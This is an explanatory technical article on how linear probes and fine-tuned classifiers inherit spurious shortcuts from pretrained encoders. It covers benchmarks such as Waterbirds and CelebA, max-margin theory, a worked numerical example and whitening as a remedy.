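# How linear probes and fine-tuned classifiers inherit shortcuts from pretrained encoders

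## Encoders, linear probes, fine-tuning and what counts as inheriting a shortcut

Most people who build an image or text classifier today start with a network that a company or university has already trained on a very large collection of pictures or text, and adapt it to their own smaller problem. This practice, called transfer learning, usually produces a more accurate classifier than training on the small dataset alone. But the classifier then depends partly on data its builder has never inspected, and large collections contain many accidental regularities, such as a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one animal. A network that relies on such a regularity instead of the animal itself has learned a shortcut.

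*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) begins with a researcher who wants to tell animals apart but has only a small set of labelled photographs. The researcher removes accidental links between animal and background and checks that every relevant subgroup has enough pictures. Because the set is too small to train on alone, the researcher downloads a network pretrained on a huge and possibly proprietary collection. The open question is whether careful preparation of the small dataset is enough.

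Suppose a researcher downloads a pretrained network to help tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. This network, called the encoder or backbone, turns each photograph into a vector of numbers called its representation. In DenseNet-121, a network common in medical imaging, the representation has 1,024 numbers. The encoder was trained on the pretraining data, and the researcher's own photographs are the downstream data. The head is the last layer, which takes the representation as input and is usually linear. A linear head multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "dog" if the total is positive.

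There are two main ways to adapt such a network. To fit a linear probe, the researcher freezes the encoder and trains only the head. Full fine-tuning starts from the downloaded weights and trains the encoder and head together. There are also compromises, such as updating only some layers. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies and found no consistent ranking among freezing the encoder, updating some layers and updating all of them. Performance alone therefore gives no general reason to rule out either linear probing or full fine-tuning.

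A linear probe can often fit its training data perfectly in many ways. When it can, training by gradient descent, or with a very weak penalty on large weights, moves the probe towards the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights of all the linear classifiers that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* to work out which features a probe will favour.

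"Probe" also has another meaning. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the practice of training a small classifier on a network's representations to find out whether they contain information about some property, such as a word's part of speech. The two kinds of probe can be mathematically identical, but they predict different things. A diagnostic probe predicts the suspected property (is there grass in the picture?), while a linear probe in the transfer-learning sense predicts the label (is it a dog?).

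### Present, relied on, inherited

The shape of a dog's muzzle is a core feature, meaning that it predicts the label wherever the classifier is meant to work. Grass is a spurious feature because it predicts "dog" only in some collections, where people photographed dogs outdoors and cats on sofas. Minority examples are the training examples in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label, here cats on grass and dogs indoors.

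Three different claims are easy to confuse: the representation contains the grass, the classifier uses the grass, and pretraining caused the classifier to use it. Evidence for one can leave the others unsettled.

Presence is the easiest to test. Researchers freeze the encoder, train a diagnostic probe to predict grass, and measure its accuracy on new photographs. But a probe can do well even when the encoder was never trained on relevant images. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tried to predict patients' race from the representations of several encoders. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. An encoder trained to detect disease gave 0.78 for Black patients. An encoder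 trained only on ordinary photographs also gave 0.78, and one with random weights still gave 0.67.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain that a linear readout can recover almost any smooth property of the input from a rich enough set of random features. In their simulation, an untrained network about 100 units wide was enough to recover the hidden variables almost perfectly. Diagnostic probes therefore need a floor for comparison, and ideally a ceiling. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* supplies both for patients' age. Age predictions from the frozen features of a network trained to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 for guessing the mean and 6.4 for a whole network trained on age.

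A classifier relies on a spurious feature to the extent that its output changes when only that feature changes. The direct test is to put grass behind the animal in a photograph and compare the predictions for the original and edited images. A feature can be present without the classifier relying on it, since the head may give no weight to the direction in which it lies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly notes that information left over from earlier processing can go unused inside a network. As Glocker and colleagues point out, successful decoding is necessary for use but not sufficient.

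A patient attribute can be easy to predict from a representation but matter little to a classifier trained on it. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimated which part of each frozen representation a linear model could predict from an attribute, subtracted that part, retrained the classifier for X-ray findings and recorded the loss in AUC. Diagnostic probes could predict patients' sex at 0.942, yet removing it lowered the classifier's AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the AUC by 0.018, the largest loss of the 24 attributes. This test is less direct than editing the image. Because the classifier is retrained after the removal, it can use a correlated feature instead, and a nonlinear probe could still recover sex from the cleaned representation.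 A small loss therefore shows that the classifier could do without the attribute's linear signal, but not quite that the original classifier did not use it.

Inheritance, or bias transfer, is a claim about cause: the downstream classifier relies on the feature, and that reliance would be absent or weaker had the encoder been pretrained without the spurious association. Write $p(x^{+})$ for the predicted probability of "dog" with grass in the picture and $p(x^{-})$ for the same animal without it. Then

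$$\text{reliance} = \text{average of } |p(x^{+}) - p(x^{-})|,$$

$$\text{inheritance} = \text{reliance with the actual encoder} - \text{reliance with the control encoder}.$$

The control encoder lacks the association but goes through the same adaptation on the same downstream data. Without it, we can't tell how much of a measured shift comes from pretraining. Suppose that adding grass shifts the probability of "dog" by 0.30 on average. If most dogs in the downstream data stand on grass, a classifier built on the control might shift by 0.25, leaving only 0.05 due to pretraining. Comparing against the control also accounts for the disturbance that any edit to a picture causes in any network.

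A good control differs from the actual encoder only in the association. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, come close to this. They assigned each class in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, one of 22 JPEG compression settings. They then trained otherwise identical encoders, varying the probability that an image received its class's setting from 0 to 100%. They classified test images by their nearest neighbours in the frozen representation, with the compression matching either the images of the right class or those of the wrong ones. The accuracy gap between these two arrangements grew with the strength of the association in pretraining, which is the cause because nothing else varied between the encoders.

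Other controls are rougher. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, compare an encoder trained to classify gender with encoders trained to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. These encoders differ in more than their link to gender, so Wang and Russakovsky use three of them and compare against the most biased. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), on cognitive biases in language models, crosses two pretrained models with two fine-tuning datasets. This design can separate the effect of pretraining as a whole from that of fine-tuning, but it cannot isolate the effect of one association in the pretraining data. A network trained from scratch is the roughest control, because it lacks everything that pretraining provides, including the gain in accuracy.

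### With and without the correlation in the downstream data

Reliance can pass from encoder to classifier by two routes, and they call for different precautions.

On the assisted route, the downstream data themselves contain the correlation. If 95% of the researcher's dogs stand on grass, grass is a useful cue even for a network trained from scratch. The encoder makes that cue easy to use. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) illustrates this with UrbanCars, a benchmark of car photographs with two built-in shortcuts. Among the pairs of images from different classes that a frozen encoder places closest together, 94.8% share at least one shortcut. A head has more difficulty separating pairs that are so close together. Holstege and colleagues add that the max-margin classifier favours features along which the representation varies widely, because small weights on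 them are enough to separate the data.

On the carry-over route, the classifier responds to the feature even though the correlation is missing from the downstream data. Suppose many dog pictures in the pretraining data had a kennel club's watermark, so some entry of the representation rises both for dogs and for the watermark. None of the researcher's photographs has a watermark, but training the head still puts positive weight on that entry because it helps to identify dogs. The classifier then labels a watermarked cat "dog". Salman and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by adding a yellow square to dog photographs in the pretraining data only.

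The researcher in the opening case has guarded against the assisted route by balancing the backgrounds. But carry-over can involve a feature that never occurs in the downstream data, such as a watermark. Inspecting those data would not reveal the problem, and accuracy on a held-out test set from the same source would look normal. To detect it, the researcher would have to suspect the watermark and add it to test images.

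Wang and Russakovsky note that some people consider it obvious that biased features carry over, while others consider it obvious that the fine-tuning data will overwrite them. Both views are plausible, and which one is right in a given case depends partly on whether the downstream data contain examples that would correct the model's reliance on those features.

### Measuring reliance and its effects

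The most common measure in this field is worst-group accuracy. One divides the test set into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, computes accuracy within each, and reports the lowest. Here is an invented result for the dog and cat classifier:

| Group | Test photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Cat indoors | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
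| Cat on grass | 25 | 15 | 60.0% |
| Dog indoors | 25 | 10 | 40.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 965 | 96.5% |

Average accuracy is 96.5% and worst-group accuracy is 40%. The failure barely lowers the average because only one photograph in twenty goes against the correlation.

A second measure is the change in prediction when the feature is added or removed, which measures reliance directly. Salman and colleagues use a version called attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the classifier gets wrong once the feature is added. If 27 of 180 correct predictions turn wrong, the rate is 15%. The rate counts only changes large enough to flip the answer, and some flips happen because the added object covers part of the animal, so it means little without a control encoder's rate for comparison.

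When the spurious feature is a person's gender, editing the image is difficult, so researchers often compare false positive rates instead. Wang and Russakovsky measure how often a classifier reports a facial attribute, such as bags under the eyes, among women without it and among men without it. If the rates are 15% and 5%, the gap is 10 percentage points. The gap depends on the threshold for a positive answer, which they set so that the share of predicted positives equals the true share.

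Worst-group accuracy and false positive gaps do not directly measure reliance on a shortcut, because groups may also differ in how hard their cases are to classify or in how common the condition is. In one of Glocker and colleagues' datasets, the false positive rate for "no finding" was 23% for Black patients and 20% for White patients. After they resampled the test set to balance race, age and disease prevalence, both rates were 20%. Kim and colleagues found that AUC differed between racial groups by an average of 0.069, while removing the linear signal of race from the representation lowered AUC by 0.0015. A gap between groups is a reason to look for a shortcut, but the model may not be using one.

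### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Three benchmarks recur throughout this literature, all in the versions from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019).

Waterbirds is a dataset of birds cut out of their original photographs and pasted onto land or water scenes, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land.

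The CelebA hair-colour task is to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond, with gender as the spurious feature. Its 162,770 training images include 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men.

The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence. These words often occur with contradiction, and only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs combine negation with entailment.

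Sagawa and colleagues fully fine-tuned pretrained encoders on all three datasets, using ResNet-50 for the images and the language encoder BERT for the text. Average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI, but worst-group test accuracy was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%. Even the worst group reached at least 99.9% on the training data, so the networks had fitted the minority training examples without learning a rule that worked for new ones.

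The worst-group figures are approximate. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, so 41.1% means 74 correct answers, with a sampling error of roughly seven points either way. They also note that Waterbirds contains some wrong labels. All three benchmarks build the correlation into the downstream data, so they test the assisted route and not carry-over. Sagawa and colleagues had no control encoder, because they were studying the training method. Their low scores are good evidence that the models relied on backgrounds, gender and negation words, but don't show how much of that reliance came from pretraining.

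## Theory: why a linear probe on frozen features prefers the spurious direction

Suppose the frozen representation of each photograph encodes both the shape of the animal's muzzle and the presence of grass, and a linear head could classify every training photograph correctly from muzzle shape alone. The trained head can still rely on grass, because training moves it towards the max-margin classifier, which may use grass as well as muzzle shape.

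### How logistic regression arrives at the max-margin classifier

Most linear probes are logistic regressions. A probe that separates dogs from cats gives each photograph the score $w \cdot x$, where $x$ is the photograph's representation and $w$ is the probe's weight vector. The label $y$ is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, so the margin $y\,(w \cdot x)$ is positive when the score has the correct sign. The logistic loss on one example is $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$, which always decreases as the margin grows.

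Training data are linearly separable if some $w$ gives every example a positive margin. Doubling such a $w$ doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite $w$ minimises it. As training continues, the norm of $w$ grows without limit, but the class the probe predicts depends only on the direction of $w$.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what that direction is. Each step of gradient descent adds up the training examples, counting each in proportion to roughly $e^{-\text{margin}}$. Take two examples with margins of 1 and 2. The second counts about a third as much as the first. Once the weights have grown tenfold the margins are 10 and 20, and the second example counts about 1/22,000 as much. Late in training, then, the updates come almost entirely from the examples closest to the boundary, known as support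 vectors. A weight vector built from these alone, suitably rescaled, solves

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training example } i,$$

which is the max-margin classifier.

A light penalty on large weights has the same result. *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* (Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, 2003) gave a condition under which the solution of a penalised problem approaches the max-margin classifier as the penalty shrinks to zero. Logistic regression meets this condition. The intuition is similar. A weaker penalty allows larger weights, and when the weights are large, the total loss depends almost entirely on the smallest margins.

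In practice, training may stop well before the probe reaches this limit. Soudry and colleagues showed that for almost every dataset, the distance to the max-margin direction shrinks only as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. Halving the distance therefore means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. The loss falls much faster, as $1/t$, so it can be near zero while the probe is still far from the max-margin direction.

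The data may also not be separable. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, point out that this is common in last-layer retraining, where practitioners refit only the head on a limited set of new examples, often about as many as the head has weights. When the data are not separable, logistic regression generally has a finite solution, and the max-margin result does not apply. The next argument starts from the max-margin problem, but a version of it holds without separability.

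### Why high-variance directions are cheap

Holstege and colleagues rewrite the problem in coordinates that show what each direction of the representation costs. Subtract the mean from the representations and compute their covariance matrix. Its eigenvectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the training data along $u_k$. For every direction with non-zero variance, define

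$$z_k = \frac{u_k \cdot x}{\sqrt{\lambda_k}}, \qquad v_k = \sqrt{\lambda_k}\,(u_k \cdot w).$$

The $z_k$ are whitened coordinates: each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. The factors of $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ cancel in the score but not in the squared length of the weights:

$$w \cdot x = \sum_k v_k z_k, \qquad \|w\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

Because $z_k$ has variance 1, $v_k^2$ is the variance that direction $k$ contributes to the scores. The second formula gives the price of that contribution, which is $1/\lambda_k$ per unit. If the variance is 25 along the grass direction and 1 along the muzzle direction, the same influence on the scores costs 0.04 through grass and 1 through the muzzle. The max-margin classifier minimises the total cost, so it leans towards grass wherever grass helps to satisfy the constraints. Whether a direction is core or spurious does not enter the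 formula. (Experiments that set two text features against each other use a related quantity, the difference a feature makes to the encoder's activations, to predict what a probe will learn.)

The derivation also implies that the max-margin classifier puts no weight on directions along which the downstream data do not vary, because such weight would lengthen $w$ without changing any training margin. If the encoder represents a watermark along a direction of its own, and no downstream photograph has the watermark, the probe gives that direction zero weight. Carry-over therefore requires the encoder to represent the watermark partly along directions that do vary downstream, like the entry in the earlier example that rises for both dogs and watermarks.

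A penalty of fixed size $\tau$ has the same effect. In whitened coordinates, penalised logistic regression minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i\,(v \cdot z_i)}\right) + \tau \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

The first term treats all directions alike, and the second penalizes low-variance directions more heavily. This holds for any positive $\tau$, even if the data are not separable. Since practitioners usually fit probes with some penalty, this version applies to more probes than the max-margin limit does.

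Practitioners typically choose $\tau$ by accuracy on held-out data, which often contain the same spurious correlation as the training set. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses regularised linear regression. It measures reliance on the spurious feature by pairing that feature with a different core feature and checking whether the output still varies with the original label. It proves a trade-off between this reliance and test loss, which implies that relying on the spurious feature can improve performance on data from the same source. Ordinary validation is therefore a poor way to choose a penalty that keeps reliance low.

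### Why a cheap feature is not enough

The max-margin classifier can ignore a feature even if it has high variance. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show this with a dataset of four distinct points in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. The core coordinate equals the label $y$. The spurious coordinate is $+B$ or $-B$ and usually has the same sign as the label. With weight $c$ on the core coordinate and $s$ on the spurious one, majority examples have margin $c + Bs$ and minority examples have margin $c - Bs$. Both margins must be at least 1, so $c \ge 1 + B|s|$. A nonzero $s$ therefore requires a larger $c$, so the smallest weights are $c = 1$ and $s = 0$.

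The result holds however large $B$ is. It also holds if 99% of the examples follow the correlation, because the constraints depend only on whether minority examples exist, not on how many there are. A max-margin probe would put no weight on grass on these data, so something else must explain why probes on richer representations do use it.

Nagarajan and colleagues fit max-margin classifiers to growing sets of handwritten digits, represented by many random features, with no spurious feature added. The norm of the classifier's weight vector grew with the number of digits it had to fit. They don't prove why this happens, but they suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples.

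Because of this growth, a classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the spurious feature. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the shortest weight vector that separates all the training data using only core features, and $w_{\text{min}}$ the shortest that does so for the minority examples alone. There are far fewer minority examples, so $w_{\text{min}}$ is much shorter. The classifier can separate the majority with the spurious feature and the minority with weights close to $w_{\text{min}}$. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two lengths a geometric skew.

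Their theorem turns the skew into bounds. With $B = 1$ and $r = \|w_{\text{min}}\| / \|w_{\text{all}}\|$, the max-margin weight on the spurious coordinate satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r = 0.04$, the spurious weight $s$ is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into −0.2. If $r = 0.9$, $s$ is at most 0.11. The bounds are loose between these values. At $r = 0.25$, for example, they only place $s$ between 0 and 3. A stronger correlation in the training data shrinks the minority, which lowers $r$ and raises the lower bound on $s$.

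The theorem assumes a deliberately easy task. The core features always determine the label, and the spurious feature takes two values, is independent of the core features within each class, and lies in a separate direction from them. A pretrained encoder's features may not meet the last condition, and Nagarajan and colleagues list entangled representations as another source of failure.

They also identify a problem that comes from stopping early. On the four-point data, gradient descent should eventually reach $s = 0$, but in their simulations the spurious share of the weights stayed well above zero even after long training. This happens because of the first steps. When a fraction $p$ of the examples follow the correlation, the initial update moves the spurious weight $(2p - 1)B$ times as far as the core weight, which is 4.5 times as far when $p = 0.95$ and $B = 5$. Later updates reverse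 this, but by then the gradients are small and the correction takes exponentially long.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. They isolated its effect in neural networks by duplicating majority images until they outnumbered minority images ten to one. Duplication does not change the max-margin problem, but networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the spurious feature. A probe trained for a limited number of steps can therefore rely on grass even when the max-margin classifier it would converge to does not.

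### A worked example

The max-margin classifier fails on the four-point dataset once we add a way to fit minority examples individually. With $y$ as before, let $a$ be +1 for grass and −1 for a sofa. Every photograph has a core coordinate $y$ and a spurious coordinate $Ba$. The majority photographs have $a = y$, and the $k$ minority photographs have $a = -y$. Each minority photograph also has a private coordinate of size $M$ that is zero in all other photographs. This coordinate represents whatever is peculiar to that picture, such as an odd shadow.

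There is no intercept. Give the core coordinate weight $c$, the spurious coordinate weight $s$ and each private coordinate a weight of size $t$, with whichever sign helps its own photograph. The constraints are

$$c + Bs \ge 1 \;\;\text{(majority)}, \qquad c - Bs + Mt \ge 1 \;\;\text{(minority)}.$$

At the solution both hold with equality, so $c = 1 - Bs$ and $t = 2Bs/M$. Substituting these into the squared length of the weights gives

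$$c^2 + s^2 + k t^2 = (1 - Bs)^2 + s^2 + \frac{4B^2 k}{M^2}\,s^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero yields

$$s = \frac{B}{B^2 + 1 + 4B^2 k / M^2}.$$

The probe has learned no weights for the peculiarities of a new minority photograph. The photograph's margin is therefore $c - Bs = 1 - 2Bs$, and the probe misclassifies it whenever $Bs$ exceeds one half.

With $k = 50$, $M = 20$ and $B = 5$, the denominator is $25 + 1 + 12.5 = 38.5$, so $s = 0.13$, $Bs = 0.65$ and $c = 0.35$. A new cat on grass has a margin of −0.30, so the probe classifies it as a dog. With the same $k$ and $M$ but $B = 1$, the denominator is 2.5, so $s = 0.4$ and $c = 0.6$. The same cat then has a margin of +0.20, and the probe classifies it correctly.

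The probe settles on this solution because its weight vector is shorter. A head that used only the muzzle would classify every photograph correctly, including new ones, but it would have $c = 1$ and a squared length of 1. The max-margin head for $B = 5$ has a squared length of only 0.35. The core weight contributes about 0.12 of that and the grass weight 0.02. The remaining 0.21 comes from the fifty private coordinates, which fit the training minority but don't help classify any other photograph.

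The two values of $B$ could describe two encoders that differ only in how strongly grass moves the representation. A diagnostic probe would recover the grass perfectly from either, since the sign of the spurious coordinate shows whether grass is present. Switching the background changes the probe's score by $2Bs$, which is 1.30 for the first encoder and 0.80 for the second. If the second served as the control, inheritance measured in scores would be 0.50. The raw weight on grass is smaller for the first encoder (0.13) than for the second (0.40), even though the first encoder's score changes more, so comparing heads by their weights without accounting for feature scale would be misleading.

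The number of minority examples matters as well:

| $B$ | $k$ | Core weight $c$ | Grass contribution $Bs$ | Margin of a new minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.67 | 0.33 | +0.34 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |

The probe has to fit each extra minority photograph through a private coordinate, and with enough of these photographs, using the muzzle instead requires a smaller weight norm. By the formula, that point is $k = M^2/4$, or 100 photographs here, beyond which no value of $B$ leads to an error. With fewer photographs, a large enough $B$ does lead to an error. For $k = 50$, this happens when $B$ is above 1.41.

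The formula doesn't depend on the number of majority photographs because the muzzle is a perfect cue in this example. A core weight large enough for one majority photograph is therefore large enough for all of them.

### Noisy core features and large models

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied overparameterised models, which have far more parameters than they need to fit every training example, in the case where the core feature is noisy. Their theoretical model has a core coordinate, a spurious coordinate and a large number $N$ of pure noise coordinates. In high dimensions, independent noise vectors are almost perpendicular, so a classifier can raise one example's margin by putting weight along its noise vector, with almost no effect on other examples. They call this memorising the example.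 The noise vector has the same role as the private coordinates above, and its length corresponds to $M$.

If the core coordinate is noisy, a head that relies on it alone must memorise the fixed fraction of training examples that the coordinate misclassifies, so its squared length grows in proportion to the number of training examples. A head that relies on a cleaner spurious coordinate has to memorise only the minority examples, so its squared length grows with the size of the minority. When the minority is a small enough share of the training set, the second head is shorter, and the max-margin classifier ends up close to it.

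Sagawa and colleagues prove that, under conditions of this kind, the worst-group error of the max-margin classifier is at least two thirds once $N$ is large enough. Without noise coordinates, a logistic regression that upweights minority examples can keep the worst-group error below one quarter. The conditions are extreme. The majority must make up at least 99.95% of the data, compared with 95% in Waterbirds, and there must be at least 100 minority examples, so the training set must contain at least 200,000 examples.

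Their simulations cover less lopsided data. With 3,000 training examples, a 90% majority and a core feature whose noise variance was 100 times that of the spurious feature, a small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%. For large models, the error levelled off at around 55%. When they replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equal in size, increasing model size no longer raised worst-group error.

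They also tested this on real images, using a frozen encoder that had not seen the benchmark. They passed Waterbirds images through a pretrained ResNet-18, expanded its representation into between 1 and 10,000 random nonlinear features, and trained a logistic regression on top with extra weight on the minority. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 random features. Among the models large enough to fit all the training data, the lowest was 42.4%. These heads are not quite ordinary linear probes because of the random expansion, but the encoder was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the part trained on top.

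Giving minority examples extra weight stops helping once the data are separable, because the max-margin constraints require a margin of at least 1 for every example, whatever its weight in the loss. Discarding majority examples until all groups are the same size does help. In the large Waterbirds models, this left 4.6% of the data and lowered worst-group error to about the level of the best small model or below. The benefit does not follow from the worked example, where a classifier using the core feature fits the majority without memorising any of it. When the core feature is noisy, the classifier may also have to memorise some majority examples, so discarding them can reduce how many it memorises.

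### Unequal margins

A linear model can rely on the spurious feature even when the core feature is noiseless and the model is not oversized. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) returns to a core coordinate that equals the label exactly, adds a spurious coordinate of size $B$ and gives every example, majority and minority, its own random noise. They trained a linear model with 300 weights on 1,000 examples, with $B = 10$ and a spurious feature that matched the label 90% of the time. The model fitted the training set perfectly, but on test data with a match rate of 10%, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing.

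Test accuracy was about 90% on examples where the spurious feature agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not, although training loss was almost zero for both groups. This fits the explanation that the model memorised the exceptions.

To prove that this happens in general, Puli and colleagues construct a classifier by multiplying each minority example's noise vector by its label, summing the results, and using a multiple of that sum as the noise weights. For a minority example, the sum includes its own noise vector, which adds a boost proportional to the number of dimensions $d$. For a majority example, it includes only unrelated vectors, whose effects largely cancel. With $d = 300$ and about 100 minority examples, the boost to each minority example is around 300 units, while the random disturbance to every example has a standard deviation of about 173. A larger $d$ widens this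 gap, so that some multiple of the sum corrects the minority examples while keeping the majority correctly classified.

They prove that if the minority is less than a tenth of the data, and both $d$ and $B$ are large enough, then with high probability the max-margin classifier responds more strongly to the spurious feature than to the core feature. Accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%. This can happen even with fewer weights than training examples, so a probe with a modest representation and plenty of data may still rely on the spurious feature.

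This conclusion is stronger than that of Nagarajan and colleagues. Puli and colleagues point out that a positive weight on the spurious feature does not imply mistakes, and they give a case with such a weight and perfect test accuracy. The worked example with $B = 1$ is another such case. Switching the background moves the score by 0.80, but the core feature still determines the prediction.

Puli and colleagues attribute the problem to the max-margin constraints, which require every margin to be at least 1 but allow some to be much larger. A head that uses grass produces large margins on the majority and small ones on the minority. Suppose training instead required the same margin $b$ on every example. Their second theorem shows that, in their setting, only one linear classifier meets this requirement when the number of examples $n$ exceeds the number of weights. That classifier puts weight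 $b$ on the core coordinate and zero on everything else. With $n$ equations in fewer than $n$ unknowns, the noise rules out any other solution.

The worked example cannot illustrate this theorem because its majority photographs have no noise and its max-margin solution uses the private coordinates to give every training photograph a margin of exactly 1. Equal margins on the training set protect against the shortcut only if the classifier cannot produce them by memorising.

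Puli and colleagues also designed loss functions that penalise margins above a chosen size and used them to train whole networks. They chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Averaged over two runs, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% with the standard loss to between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, and from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA. Because training could also change the encoders, the gains cannot be attributed to the head alone.

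### Whitening as a test of the mechanism

If probes rely on spurious features because high-variance directions need smaller weights, then equalizing the variance should reduce that reliance. Holstege and colleagues whiten the representation before fitting the head, which sets every non-zero $\lambda_k$ to 1. The squared length becomes $\sum_k v_k^2$, so high-variance directions no longer add less to it. Whitening requires no group labels or knowledge of the spurious feature.

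Holstege and colleagues show that the max-margin classifier on whitened data minimises the average squared margin in the original data, subject to every margin being at least 1, so it penalises margins that are larger than necessary. A gain from whitening therefore supports both the variance account and the uniform-margin account, without favouring either. Whitening would not change the worked example, because all the margins there already equal 1.

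Simulations match the theory's predictions about whitening. Holstege and colleagues generated 1,000 training examples in which the spurious coordinate had five times the scale of the core coordinate and the two matched 90% of the time. Whitened probes reached nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, and remained well ahead of ordinary probes when there were more. For the case with more noise coordinates than examples, the researchers derive the weights that a whitened probe approaches as the dataset grows. At the simulation's noise levels, the core coordinate gets a weight of about 0.97, and the spurious coordinate contributes about 0.02 to the score regardless of its scale.

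Whitening inflates noise when the number of dimensions is close to the number of examples, because some directions then have almost no variance in the sample and whitening divides by that variance. Holstege and colleagues counter this with an estimator that adjusts the eigenvalues before whitening.

The experiments on real benchmarks used logistic regressions with a penalty chosen from 24 values by class-balanced validation accuracy, so the fixed-penalty version of the theory applies. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds and also improved it significantly on CelebA, but the change on MultiNLI was not statistically significant.

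Holstege and colleagues checked whether whitening had changed the heads as the theory predicts. For each head, they computed the variance of its scores divided by the squared length of its weights, a ratio that is high when the head uses high-variance directions. In all three benchmarks, ordinary probes lined up with the directions with the largest eigenvalues, and whitened probes with directions with much smaller ones. This makes the Waterbirds gain stronger evidence for the mechanism, because whitening also shifted the heads toward lower-variance directions, as predicted.

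The results for standardisation fit less well. Standardisation rescales each entry of the representation to variance 1 but leaves the correlations between entries. It also moved the heads towards lower-variance directions, though not as far as whitening did. On Waterbirds, standardised probes scored 23.6 points below whitened probes, which puts them about 10 points below probes with no preprocessing. Standardisation should have helped a little if using high-variance directions less always reduced reliance on the background, so it evidently also matters which low-variance directions a head uses instead.

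The MultiNLI results show a more basic limit of the derivation. Whitening shifted the heads to lower-variance directions there too, but worst-group accuracy stayed about the same. The derivation shows that a penalised linear head favours high-variance directions. That spurious features lie along those directions is a separate assumption about the encoder and the data. A background fills much of an image and may well dominate its representation, whereas "no" or "never" is a single word in a sentence. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense, and that a classifier may need them to judge entailment correctly.

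Equalising the directions could do harm when the core feature has the higher variance. Yoshida and Nitanda (2025), in *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?*, trained small two-layer networks on synthetic data with noisy labels and rescaled the gradients to emphasise either high- or low-variance input directions. Emphasising high variance limited overfitting when the useful signal lay along the direction of greatest variance, and emphasising low variance worked better when it lay along the direction of least variance. They found the same dependence in tests where the spurious correlation changed between training and testing. These networks learned their own features, unlike probes, but the benefit of whitening likewise depends on where the core and spurious features lie.

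The whitening experiments also provide limited evidence about inheritance, because Holstege and colleagues fully fine-tuned every encoder on the benchmark before freezing it and fitting the probe. They fine-tuned the ResNet-50 networks for 50 epochs on Waterbirds or CelebA, and BERT for five on MultiNLI. In additional tests with newer encoders, they fine-tuned DINO, an image encoder pretrained without labels, for 120 epochs on Waterbirds and 60 on CelebA, and the language encoder DeBERTa for three on MultiNLI.

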